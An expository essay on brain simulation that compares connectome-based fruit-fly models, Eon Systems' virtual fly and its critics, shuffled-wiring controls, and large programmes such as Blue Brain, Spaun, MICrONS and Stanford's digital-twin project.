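A program can read digits or spot a failing server without a body, but animals use their brains mainly to move, find food and escape danger. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposed an embodied Turing test. An artificial animal, whether a robot or a simulation, passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from that of the living animal. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Hawkins and LeCun both signed the proposal, although LeCun had earlier complained about Hawkins's lack of benchmarks.

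Zador and colleagues argue from evolution that matching animals' senses and movements is most of the work of building general intelligence, and that the remaining step to human level would be much smaller. Animals have been refining perception and movement for over 500 million years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. When Zador and colleagues wrote this, language models could already hold fluent conversations, so machines were not acquiring abilities in the order that animals evolved them. They answered that such models still struggled with cause and effect and with physical common sense because the models had no experience of the world.

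They suggest building the test in stages, from worms and flies to fish, rodents and primates. The simplest artificial animals would only have to move towards food and away from threats. Later ones would have to combine smell with sight, return to places they had visited, and handle objects precisely. Researchers would score each one against recordings of how its species behaves.

A model with the wrong mechanism is unlikely to reproduce everything a beaver does, but it could easily reproduce a few seconds of walking, and even the full embodied Turing test measures only behaviour. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* requires a brain model to behave in a closed loop, meaning that its actions change what it senses next, and to have internal parts that correspond to identifiable brain regions, cell types and chemical signals. A black box that moved exactly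 like a beaver would pass the embodied Turing test but not meet this standard.

### Two fly models tested without a body

Among animals with legs, the fruit fly is the best candidate so far for simulating a nervous system that controls a body, because researchers have a connectome of its brain and detailed simulations of its body. Later virtual flies used parts from two models published in 2024, which researchers had first tested against neuroscience data without a simulated body.

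*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne et al., 2024) simulates 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain. In every simulated neuron, the voltage leaks back towards a resting level, and each pulse from a connected neuron pushes it up or down. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse and its voltage resets. The size of each push depends on the number of synapses between the two neurons, taken from the connectome, and its direction depends on the sending neuron's predicted neurotransmitter. Shiu and colleagues took the electrical constants from earlier studies, which left one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse. They did not train the model.

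A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it eats with. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis's largest segment. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons on only one side activated the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly than the one on the same side, which is consistent with how real flies curve the proboscis towards food.

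They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would drive MN9, and 10 of those 11 did make flies extend the proboscis. So did four of the 95 types that the model had predicted would do nothing. That is 95% accuracy overall, but a model that always predicted "no effect" would have scored 87%, because only 14 types had an effect. The positive predictions are much better evidence, because only about 13% of types picked at random would have made flies extend the proboscis.

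The model also predicted effects that were not already known. Earlier work suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding, though not enough to stop the response to strong sugar. Experiments with light confirmed both effects. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to a neuron that triggers antennal grooming, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would activate it strongly, and calcium imaging confirmed this.

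Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiment. The figure falls to 84% if the screen of 106 cell types is excluded. Some predictions failed because simulated neurons are silent until something excites them. Switching on an inhibitory neuron by itself therefore has no effect in the model, although in a living fly it can release other cells from inhibition. The model also leaves out the slower chemical signals that change how neurons respond, and it failed on a cell type that appears to depend on them.

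In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the circuits that detect motion. The connectome showed the connections among 45,669 neurons of 64 types, but not how quickly each type responds or how strong the synapses between any two types are. They set these 734 unknown values by training the model to estimate motion in video clips, without any recordings of neural activity.

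Lappalainen and colleagues' model is therefore both a connectome model and a task-trained network, and they tested it against recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons in the fly's visual system respond mainly to brightening and others to darkening. Of the 50 versions of the model they trained, the ten that did best on the task together predicted this preference correctly for all 32 cell types in which experiments had established it. They also correctly predicted that two families of cells, T4 and T5, respond to movement in one direction.

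Both the wiring and the task contributed to the model's ability to predict neural activity. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the model still got brightness preferences right but predicted direction poorly. When it was trained on the task but had only coarse information about which cell types connect, it predicted neural activity poorly.

However, the task score was a weak guide to the mechanism. One type of cell, T4c, prefers upward motion in real flies. Among the 50 versions, the average task error was 5.297 for those in which T4c preferred upward motion, 5.316 for those in which it preferred downward motion, and 5.357 for those in which it had no preference. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, puts the error of a network that always reports no motion at 5.77, so the gap between the upward and downward groups was about 4% of the improvement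 from training. A recording from T4c separates these two groups immediately. Choosing the versions that matched that recording also gave the right brightness preferences for two of the cell types that feed into T4c.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested their method on artificial networks. They built networks that read handwritten digits, to stand in for brains with known wiring, and trained copies that had the same connections but weren't given their strengths. The activity of the copies' units correlated with that of the originals at 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections, and at 0.38 when they had 80%. Real neurons connect to only a small fraction of other neurons, so a connectome may constrain a model of a brain more than it would constrain a densely connected artificial network.

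### Eon Systems's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fly that walks through a sandpit towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Beside the fly, a cloud of flickering dots represents its brain. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly.

A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the system. It joins the two models described above to NeuroMechFly, a body with 87 joints that another group had built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The parts run in a loop:

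1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as dust collecting on the antennae or a leg touching sugar. The software activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu and colleagues' brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads the activity of a few neurons that Eon chose by hand. Most are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. One called oDN1 sets forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, and others start grooming. The motor neuron MN9 starts feeding.
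4. Controllers in the body turn these commands into joint movements for the next 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The controllers can already produce walking because their makers trained them to imitate real flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control walking, and Eon simulated none of them. Lappalainen and colleagues' model supplied activity for the visual neurons, but Eon called this activity somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on what the simulated fly did. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the lit-up neurons in the video come from this activity.

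A short script could therefore have produced much the same video. Its rules could be "if there is dust, groom", "if there is food, eat" and "otherwise walk towards the taste", and the body's controllers would produce the movements. Carboncopies, which promotes research on brain emulation, adds that the controllers can turn even noisy or badly timed commands into a normal step. A simulated body driven by a random number generator or another animal's brain might therefore also move like a fly. The virtual world may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment, so the brain model never has to choose between actions.

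The brain model in the loop may still reproduce some of what a real fly brain does. Shiu and colleagues had shown that sugar neurons drive MN9 and that antennal touch neurons drive grooming neurons, and had checked much of this in living flies. But the video adds almost nothing to that evidence. A more informative demonstration would have used a situation where the brain model and the obvious script predict different behaviour. For instance, bitter tastes suppress the response to sugar in the brain model, so the virtual fly should refuse food that is both sweet and bitter, while a fly following the script would eat it.

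Eon conceded most of this in its post. It said the fly performs only a handful of behaviours and that a 15-millisecond step may be too slow for some of them. The simulated brain has no hunger, learning or hormones. Eon chose the rules that turn neural activity into movement somewhat arbitrarily, and used only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. It warned against taking the result as proof that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does, and called the fly "a research platform and a demonstration platform".

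Eon defended the design by comparing descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. Someone who knows the positions of these controls can predict what the car will do without simulating its engine. This is a fair reason for leaving out the nerve cord, because experiments have tied several descending neurons to particular behaviours. But it doesn't show that the simulated brain works like a fly's, because the simulated body would respond in the same way to any controller that sent it the same signals.

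The company also defended its use of the word "upload". Andregg told The Verge that he thought of uploading as having different levels. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 brain model and now heads engineering at Eon, was more cautious in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He agreed that the fly is not a full copy and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. By Andregg's definition, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload two years before Eon gave it a body.

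### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In the same article, Srinivas Turaga, the senior author of the visual-system model, said that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Brunton, whose debate with Mineault was partly about how much bodies matter, had already begun an experiment of that kind, and her group rushed to release the results two weeks after Eon's announcement.

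*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill, 2026) describes a simulated worm brain connected to a simulated fly body. The brain has the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, and the strength and sign of each connection come from the worm's connectome and neurotransmitters. The body has 148 sensors that measure its joint angles and how fast they change. Random connections carry these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a signal about the fly's knee might go to a neuron that a worm uses for smell.

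An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points in the fly's six legs. The group used deep reinforcement learning to train this network to copy the recorded joint movements of real walking flies, and left the worm's connections and the random input connections unchanged.

The simulated fly walked very realistically, with leg coordination like that of real flies, although combining a worm's wiring with a fly's body makes no biological sense. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons controlling its leg muscles than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can produce realistic behaviour even when its biology is wrong. They suggest that the worm's wiring only supplied varied, changing signals for the trained network to combine, and that a random network would have worked equally well.

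They didn't test that suggestion. eLife published three reviews with the preprint, and one reviewer asked them to run such a test by replacing the worm's wiring with a random network, a shuffled version of the wiring or other simple systems. The reviewer agreed that the warning was needed but found the study lacking in rigour. The reviewer also argued that the warning applies to any model with many trained parameters, not only those trained by reinforcement learning, and that copying a short stretch of walking may not be a very demanding task.

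The other two reviewers questioned whether the sphinx is as meaningless as its makers say. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and walking is also rhythmic, so the worm's circuits may have supplied a useful rhythm. One reviewer suspected that the worm's wiring would do much worse at other behaviours, such as navigating by sight, and asked how anyone could have recognised a meaningless model from its results. Brunton's group knew the sphinx was wrong because they had made it that way. A team that used a fly's brain instead, with sensible inputs, would not know in advance if its model was wrong.

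If one absurd model can walk, then walking doesn't prove a model right. To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers also need to know how often wrong models walk, so they have to train many wrong models in the same way as the supposedly right one.

### Real fly wiring against rewired copies

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. Their Fly-connectomic Graph Model controls a simulated fly body through a network with the wiring of the whole fly brain. Each neuron's state consists of 32 numbers. Each connection's strength is its number of excitatory synapses minus its number of inhibitory ones. Training leaves the connections fixed and adjusts a set of numbers describing each neuron, the rule by which neurons update their state, and the small networks that handle sensory input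 and movement output.

The researchers first trained the model to copy an ordinary neural network that could already control the body, then improved it by reinforcement learning. They did the same with three main comparison networks. One was a rewired copy of the fly's connectome, in which every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but had different partners. Another had the same numbers of neurons and connections, but with the connections placed completely at random. The third was an ordinary layered network with more trainable parameters than the fly model.

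The network with the fly's wiring learned fastest and copied its teacher most closely. After all the training, Jin and colleagues measured by how many degrees each simulated fly's angle differed from its target while it walked at different speeds and turned at different rates.

| Network | 2 cm/s, straight | 3 cm/s, straight | 3 cm/s, turning at 4 rad/s | 3 cm/s, turning at 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
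| Fly wiring with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring with all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired copy | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random wiring | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The comparison between the top row and the rewired copy isn't quite fair, because the full fly model included synapse counts and signs, whereas Jin and colleagues gave every connection in the rewired and random networks the same strength. The fly model with equal connections is the proper match for the rewired copy, and it still had smaller errors in all four conditions. In the sharpest turn, though, its lead over the rewired copy was only about half of the full model's lead. The fly's pattern of connections therefore helped, and the synapse counts and signs helped further where control was hardest.

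This is consistent with the digital sphinx. Brunton's group showed that a network with the wrong wiring can walk, and Jin and colleagues found the same. Their rewired copy and their ordinary layered network both learned to walk, and the teacher that the fly model copied was itself an ordinary network. If the test is only whether the simulated fly walks, right and wrong wiring both pass, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The real wiring's advantage appears only when researchers measure how fast each network learns and how accurately it steers.

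The more a model can learn outside its wiring, the less its behaviour reveals about the wiring. In Shiu and colleagues' brain model, which had one free parameter, sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled connection weights. In the sphinx, a large trained network stood between the worm's neurons and the legs and could make up for whatever the wiring lacked. Jin and colleagues' fly model falls between the two, with fixed connections but a great deal of training around them.

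Better steering is also not evidence that the model works like a fly's brain. Jin and colleagues compress everything the body senses into 32 numbers and send the same 32 to every sensory neuron, so a neuron that detects smells in a real fly gets the same input as one that detects touch. A single trained network turns the activity of all the output neurons into movement. The connections between brain and body are therefore nearly as artificial as the sphinx's. The model's wiring also comes only from the brain, although leg coordination in a fly happens mostly in the nerve cord.

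The fly's wiring may help because it has clusters, hubs or short routes that make a network easy to train, which any animal's nervous system might have. Researchers could test this by training the same model with the wiring of a piece of mouse cortex, cut to a similar size. If it learned as fast as the fly's wiring did, the advantage would come from something that many nervous systems share. If it learned no faster than the rewired copy, that would suggest the fly's own circuits matter. Brunton's group could run the opposite experiment by replacing the worm's wiring in the sphinx with a fly's and measuring how much the walking improves.

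### How a control can mislead

A shuffled connectome is a good control only if the shuffling destroys what the researchers want to test and leaves the rest alone. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) shows how such a control can go wrong. Park simulated small creatures that searched for food, some with a simplified version of the fly's brain wiring and others with randomised copies of it. After 600 generations of random changes and selection of the most successful, the creatures with randomised wiring did better than those with the fly's.

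Randomising the wiring had created shortcuts from smell to movement. In the fly's wiring, only 0.012% of the output of the smell neurons goes directly to the descending neurons that command movement. Standard shuffling raised this to more than 10%, and in Park's simple world a creature that reacts directly to a smell does well. When Park shuffled only the connections in between, keeping all those from the senses and all those onto the descending neurons, the real and shuffled wiring did about equally well on average. Adding the shortcuts to the fly's wiring raised its fitness in all ten repetitions, but rewiring the same connections without creating shortcuts made no difference.

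Jin and colleagues made their rewired copy with a similar shuffle, which may also have created shortcuts, though the rewired copy did worse in their task. Such comparisons would be easier to interpret if papers reported how many connections separate the senses from the outputs in each network.

Liu examines another source of bias. A connectome doesn't specify how excitable each kind of neuron is, so modellers often adjust such settings until the model with the real wiring works, then reuse them for the shuffled versions, which favours the real wiring. Liu demonstrated this by rotating every connection in Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model through 180 degrees. The rotated network can detect motion almost as well as the original if its settings suit it. With settings copied from the original, its error was 32% higher, while a network with its connections scrambled across space did only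 7% worse. Copying the settings therefore made a nearly harmless change look much more damaging than a destructive one.

The usual remedy is to tune each network separately, but in one case this wasn't enough. Liu modelled the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that learns which smells go with reward or punishment. The real output wiring was 0.09 more accurate than a shuffled version, whether Liu tuned both networks on the real wiring or each on its own. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with what is known about the activity of one cell type, the real wiring was 0.09 less accurate. At the activity implied by more precise imaging data, the model with the real wiring learned in only 1 of 120 settings. Liu takes this as a fault in the model, since real flies do learn.

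Other conclusions held up no matter how Liu tuned the networks. Separate pathways for reward and punishment improved learning. In the circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing, the real wiring could keep a steady bump of activity, like a compass needle, in 42% of the 400 settings Liu tried, while wiring shuffled throughout the circuit could not do so in any of them.

*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), a pilot study of the same compass circuit, trained networks with real and shuffled wiring to remember a heading, and let training adjust how strongly neurons respond. Over 40 time steps, the most heavily shuffled wiring held a heading as well as the real wiring did. Liu, by contrast, varied only six settings for the whole circuit, so Liu's shuffled networks had far less opportunity to compensate for their wiring.

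The shuffled networks in the pilot still differed from those with real wiring in their internal activity. In all four networks that learned the task with real wiring, activity formed a ring, with neighbouring headings producing neighbouring patterns, as in the fly's compass. None of the 12 shuffled networks formed a ring. These are very few networks, but the result shows how a neural test can distinguish networks that score the same on a task.

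It also partly answers the eLife reviewer who asked how researchers could recognise a meaningless model from its results. They can look inside the model for patterns that experimenters have found in the animal, as Carboncopies also recommends. They can also predict what happens when a neuron stops working, as Shiu and colleagues did. If researchers silenced the steering neuron DNa02 on one side of Eon's virtual fly, the fly might walk in circles, or correct its course as the taste of food under its legs changed. They could then silence the same neuron in living flies and compare the paths. A brain model without a body couldn't make this prediction, because the path depends on how each step changes what the fly senses next.

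## The order large research programmes chose

Eon Systems assembled its simulated fly from parts that other groups had published, but a programme that builds a brain model from scratch has to decide early whether to spend its money on matching brain data or on getting the model to perform tasks. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland began with data, the Canadian model Spaun began with tasks, and the American programme MICrONS funded both at once.

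The histories of large research programmes are case reports, so they can't show which order works better. There are very few such programmes, and they also differed in budget, decade and aim. Suppose that of four programmes, the two that put tasks first succeeded and the two that put data first failed. Even if the order made no difference, the two successes would both be tasks-first programmes one time in six by chance.

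### Blue Brain and the rat's cortex

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started Blue Brain in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. He wanted to rebuild a mammal's brain in a computer cell by cell, beginning with a small block of rat cortex. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes the finished block. It represents 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, and contains about 31,000 neurons. The group measured a sample of real cells and sorted them into 55 types by layer and shape, or 207 when they also considered electrical behaviour.

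They then placed reconstructed cells in the block and looked for points where the branches of one cell came close to those of another. Such points far outnumber real synapses, so the group kept only enough to match two measurements, the density of synapse-forming swellings along the axons and the usual number of synapses between two connected cells. This left about 37 million synapses.

The researchers used the simulated block to repeat experiments that laboratories had done on slices of cortex and on living animals. They reported that it reproduced the results "without parameter tuning", meaning that they had not adjusted its settings to make the whole network behave properly. Newell had praised the same discipline in Dansereau's model of mental multiplication. A match is more impressive without tuning, because a modeller with thousands of adjustable numbers can usually fit a model to a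 handful of results.

Even so, the match doesn't confirm the model. With 55 cell types, a sending type can be paired with a receiving type in 3,025 ways. The group had direct measurements for only a small fraction of these pairings and filled in the rest by rule. Other reasonable rules might have reproduced the same experiments, just as simulated rhythm circuits with widely different conductances behave alike. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note more generally that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters, and call for experiments that perturb chosen neurons. Two of these colleagues, Shiu and Arkhipov, build large brain simulations themselves.

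*The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) quotes the journal eLife's later, harsher assessment of a recent paper from the collaboration. eLife judged the results solid but said a much smaller part of the model could probably have produced them. If so, their agreement with experiment hardly tested the rest of the model.

By then Blue Brain had grown into the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme with a budget of about a billion euros and more than 100 institutions. Neuroscientists protested in open letters, and Markram lost the leadership in 2015. The project shifted some of its work to building software and databases for other researchers. Mineault blames poor management, Markram's promises and the decision to simulate details that nobody had the tools to measure. He cites the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini, who warned in 2014 that putting every subcellular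 detail into a vast simulation was unlikely to reveal what the circuit computes.

Mineault compares the Human Brain Project with the Allen Institute in Seattle, which promised atlases of cell types, connections and responses in the same period and delivered them. Both put data first, but the Allen Institute collected data it knew how to collect, while the Human Brain Project tried to simulate a brain from data that mostly didn't exist. This comparison is more useful than one between putting data first and putting tasks first, though the two organisations also differed in how well they were run.

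### The quarrel over a cat-scale simulation

Markram had defended biological detail in public long before the rat paper. In 2009 he promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. That November Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM presented a simulation with about as many neurons and synapses as a cat's cortex, and won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer that the work was a hoax and a "mass deception of the public".

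IBM had used point neurons, which treat each cell as a point with no branches. According to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009), Markram said these left out 99.999% of the brain. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation* (2009) reported that he didn't think the simulation reached even the level of an ant's brain. Modha had claimed less than the headlines did. Before the announcement, he said that the simulation was not as powerful as a cat's brain in function, and he told journalists to call it "cat-scale".

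The two men had different aims, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) explains. Markram wanted to understand brain disorders and, eventually, consciousness. Modha's funding came from SyNAPSE, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA to build electronics modelled on the brain. For that purpose, the achievement was spreading one network across 147,000 processors and 144 terabytes of memory while keeping their workloads within 0.3% of one another. SyNAPSE went on to fund TrueNorth, a chip with a million simple spiking neurons that IBM unveiled in 2014. The programme therefore produced the kind of electronics it set out to build, whether or not its cat-scale network showed anything about cat brains.

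Neither side proposed a test that could settle the dispute. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* says the dispute was mainly about what it means to model a cat's brain, and that both groups' simulations ran much slower than real time. Nobody tested either simulation on tasks that cats perform, such as finding a mouse or landing on their feet.

Markram's standard also sets no clear limit on how much detail a model needs. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, asked IEEE Spectrum what would follow if the essential unit were the synaptic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron's branch where a synapse forms, rather than the neuron itself. Someone who simulated the chemistry inside every spine could then have dismissed Blue Brain for the same reasons Markram dismissed IBM's work.

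IEEE Spectrum remarked that nobody had yet simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. Fifteen years later, Shiu and colleagues simulated the neural part of that reaction using a brain model made of point neurons. For that reaction, the fly's wiring mattered more than the branches and ion channels whose absence had angered Markram. This doesn't show that point neurons are good enough to simulate everything a cat does.

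### Spaun's eight tasks

Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo started with behaviour. In *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (2012), Eliasmith named Blue Brain and IBM's project among the simulations that had focused on size and detail. He argued that simulating a complex brain does not by itself explain how its activity produces behaviour.

His group's model, Spaun, has 2.5 million spiking neurons, divided among parts that stand for regions of the cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Its only input is a series of small images of characters, and its only output is what it writes with a simulated arm that has mass and inertia. The letter A and a number specify which of eight tasks it should do. The researchers don't change the model between tasks.

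| Task | What Spaun has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Draw a digit in the handwriting it sees | Reproduces the style of the original |
| Recognition | Write the same digit in its own hand | 94% correct on new MNIST digits, against about 98% for people |
| Learning from reward | Find which of three choices pays best | Adapts when the odds change |
| List memory | Write back a list of digits | 17 of 22 human averages fall inside the model's 95% confidence intervals |
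| Counting | Count on a given number of steps | Matches people's reaction times and how their variability grows |
| Questions | Say which digit is in a given place, or where a given digit is | Yields a new prediction about human behaviour |
| Finding a rule | Infer from examples that 0 0 7 4 becomes 7 4, then apply the rule to new digits | First neural model to solve the task, according to Eliasmith |
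| Reasoning | Complete a pattern such as 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? | 88% after adjustment for comparison, against 89% for people on similar problems |

The list task shows how the model works. When Spaun sees a digit, its visual part compresses the image into a short pattern of firing, and another part converts this into a pattern that stands for the concept, such as "two". Spaun then combines the concept with a pattern for its place in the list and adds the result to a single memory. For the list 2, 7, 4 the memory is

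M = (TWO ⊗ P₁) + (SEVEN ⊗ P₂) + (FOUR ⊗ P₃)

P₁, P₂ and P₃ stand for the three places, and ⊗ is convolution, which merges two patterns into one of the same length. When a question mark appears, the basal ganglia switch the model from storing to recalling. Spaun approximately undoes the convolution for each place in turn, recovers a noisy version of the concept, and converts it into commands for the arm.

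Longer lists put more items into the same memory, so Spaun makes more errors. It also remembers the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, as people do. Marr thought this kind of evidence, about where performance breaks down, was the best guide to an algorithm. Seventeen of the 22 human averages fell inside the intervals. About 21 should if the model were exactly right and psychologists had measured the averages perfectly, so the match is good, though not perfect. The group had not tuned the model to produce this match. Four time constants, taken from measurements of neurotransmitters, govern the timing of Spaun's responses in every task.

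The model's success on the eight tasks is weaker evidence about the brain than its pattern of errors is. Eliasmith's group computed most of the connection strengths by optimisation, so that each part would perform a function the group had chosen. The success therefore shows that this scheme can run on spiking neurons, not that the matching brain regions compute those functions. The recognition score is also modest for MNIST, on which very simple programs do almost as well.

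Eliasmith also notes that Spaun can't learn an entirely new task, can't move its eyes, and has little knowledge beyond the digits from 0 to 9. He adds that the model lacks many brain areas, has too few neurons in those it includes, and has cells that don't always fire as irregularly as real ones.

In a 2014 review, Eliasmith and Oliver Trujillo argued further against the data-first camp. They wanted large models to stay closely tied to behaviour and modellers to be able to vary the amount of detail. They objected to projects that insist on one correct level of detail and expect interesting behaviour to emerge from it.

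A defender of Blue Brain could reply that Spaun's simple cells can't show what a drug that blocks one ion channel would do. Eliasmith, Jan Gosmann and Xuan Choo addressed this in 2016 by replacing some of Spaun's neurons with detailed ones that have branches and ion channels. Spaun still did the tasks they tried. They then simulated tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, and measured how Spaun's behaviour changed. Because Spaun could already do tasks, they could find out whether a detail mattered by checking whether it changed performance. Blue Brain lacked this test because its block of cortex performed no task. To learn whether Spaun's behaviour changes as an animal's would, they would need data from animals given the same poison.

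### Test batteries that modellers didn't choose

Spaun resembles the single program that Newell proposed for many small tasks. Its reasoning task comes from an intelligence test, Raven's Progressive Matrices. But Eliasmith's group picked the eight tasks, just as Numenta picked the files in its benchmark. Two earlier proposals would have given modellers less choice of tests.

In 2003 the psychologists John Anderson and Christian Lebiere published the Newell test, a set of 12 criteria that combines two lists of requirements Newell had drawn up for any theory of the mind. A theory should explain, among other things, how people behave flexibly, respond in real time, use a vast store of knowledge, speak, learn and develop, and how a brain could do all this. The test therefore covers both tasks and biology, and makes it harder for theorists to report only a theory's strengths.

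Anderson and Lebiere graded their own theory, ACT-R, and the classical neural networks of the 1980s. The networks did well on language and development, which their makers had studied intensively, and ACT-R did well on responding in real time. ACT-R's low marks came largely on subjects that its makers had not yet worked on much. Anderson and Lebiere relied on their own judgement rather than on tests of the programs, and they had an interest in the result. The grades can show a research group what it has neglected, but they don't measure how strongly the evidence favours one approach over the other.

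DARPA's programme on biologically inspired cognitive architectures, which began in 2005, aimed to produce working artificial agents with designs drawn from psychology and neuroscience. Shane Mueller and colleagues developed the Cognitive Decathlon to test them. An agent with a real or simulated body would have had to recognise objects, search a scene, find its way around, control its movements, remember what it had seen and learn new words. Many of the tasks came from psychology laboratories, so the testers could have compared an agent's mistakes with people's.

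DARPA ended the programme after the design stage, before any agent took the test, so the decathlon is no evidence that task batteries separate right models from wrong ones. It might have separated them better than MNIST or a few seconds of walking, because one set of mechanisms would have had to produce human-like errors on many different tasks.

### MICrONS paid for a map and for algorithms

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran the largest attempt to pursue both aims together, MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks). It started in 2016, was planned to last five years, and cost about $100 million. Three teams, led by Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Baylor College of Medicine, had to record activity in a cubic millimetre of rodent cortex, map the wiring of the same tissue, and use what they learned to write better machine-learning programs.

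IARPA named three abilities that the programs should eventually have, with the aim of approaching human proficiency. One-shot learning means recognising a new kind of object after a single example, unsupervised clustering means sorting unlabelled items into sensible groups, and scene parsing means dividing a picture into its objects and their parts. A cortical theory would thus be tested both against neural data from mice and on computer tasks, although mouse visual cortex is an odd source for models meant to approach human proficiency.

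The mapping half of the programme produced lasting results. The Baylor team, with the Allen Institute and Princeton, mapped more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. It released the data publicly in 2021, and a set of papers in Nature journals followed in 2025. More than 150 researchers were involved, according to Neuroscience News' *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*. Other groups now use the data for purposes that IARPA didn't specify, including testing the mouse foundation model's predictions against anatomy.

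The machine-learning half of the programme produced less. In its best-known result, from 2019, Zhe Li, Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained a network to classify images and to treat images as similar if they evoked similar activity in mouse visual cortex. It classified noisy images more accurately than a network trained only to classify. This improvement came from recordings of activity, not from the wiring, which was the expensive part of the programme. The finished wiring map arrived as the programme was ending, so the teams had little time to turn it into algorithms. By 2021, large networks trained on text and images could already learn some new tasks from a few examples without any cortical map.

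A mapping project also has an easier test. Anyone can check whether a team has traced a cubic millimetre of tissue, and the map stays useful even if all its makers' theories turn out to be wrong. The algorithms had to compete with those of an industry that was spending far more money and improving every year. The fact that the map survived better therefore doesn't show that mapping should come before building.

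A wiring map alone doesn't explain the tissue either. Nuno da Costa of the Allen Institute told Neuroscience News that a circuit diagram makes it easier to fix a broken radio. That is true for someone who knows what radios do. Jonas and Kording had the full diagram of a microprocessor, and their analyses still didn't show how it ran a game.

### Stanford's digital twin

Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched the newest of these programmes on 2 November 2026. It plans to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years and train a foundation model on the recordings, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are funding the programme, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

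The plan is to collect about 140 hours of data per person, compared with about an hour and a half for Meta's TRIBE v2. Even if the digital twin works poorly, that much data per person could show whether complex features of language models matter more than Feghhi and colleagues could detect.

The programme only partly fits either approach. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), it will run ten recording campaigns, each adding a new area of mental life. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The model has to match their behaviour as well as their brain activity. Kriegeskorte and Douglas would prefer that a model perform a task before researchers compare it with brains, but the programme doesn't require this.

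The researchers will scan participants in separate sessions with two kinds of scanner. A strong 7-tesla fMRI machine locates brain activity well but is slow, while a wearable MEG helmet with magnetic sensors tracks it by the millisecond but locates it poorly. The model therefore has to combine responses from different sessions, and participants who see the same scene in both may remember it the second time.

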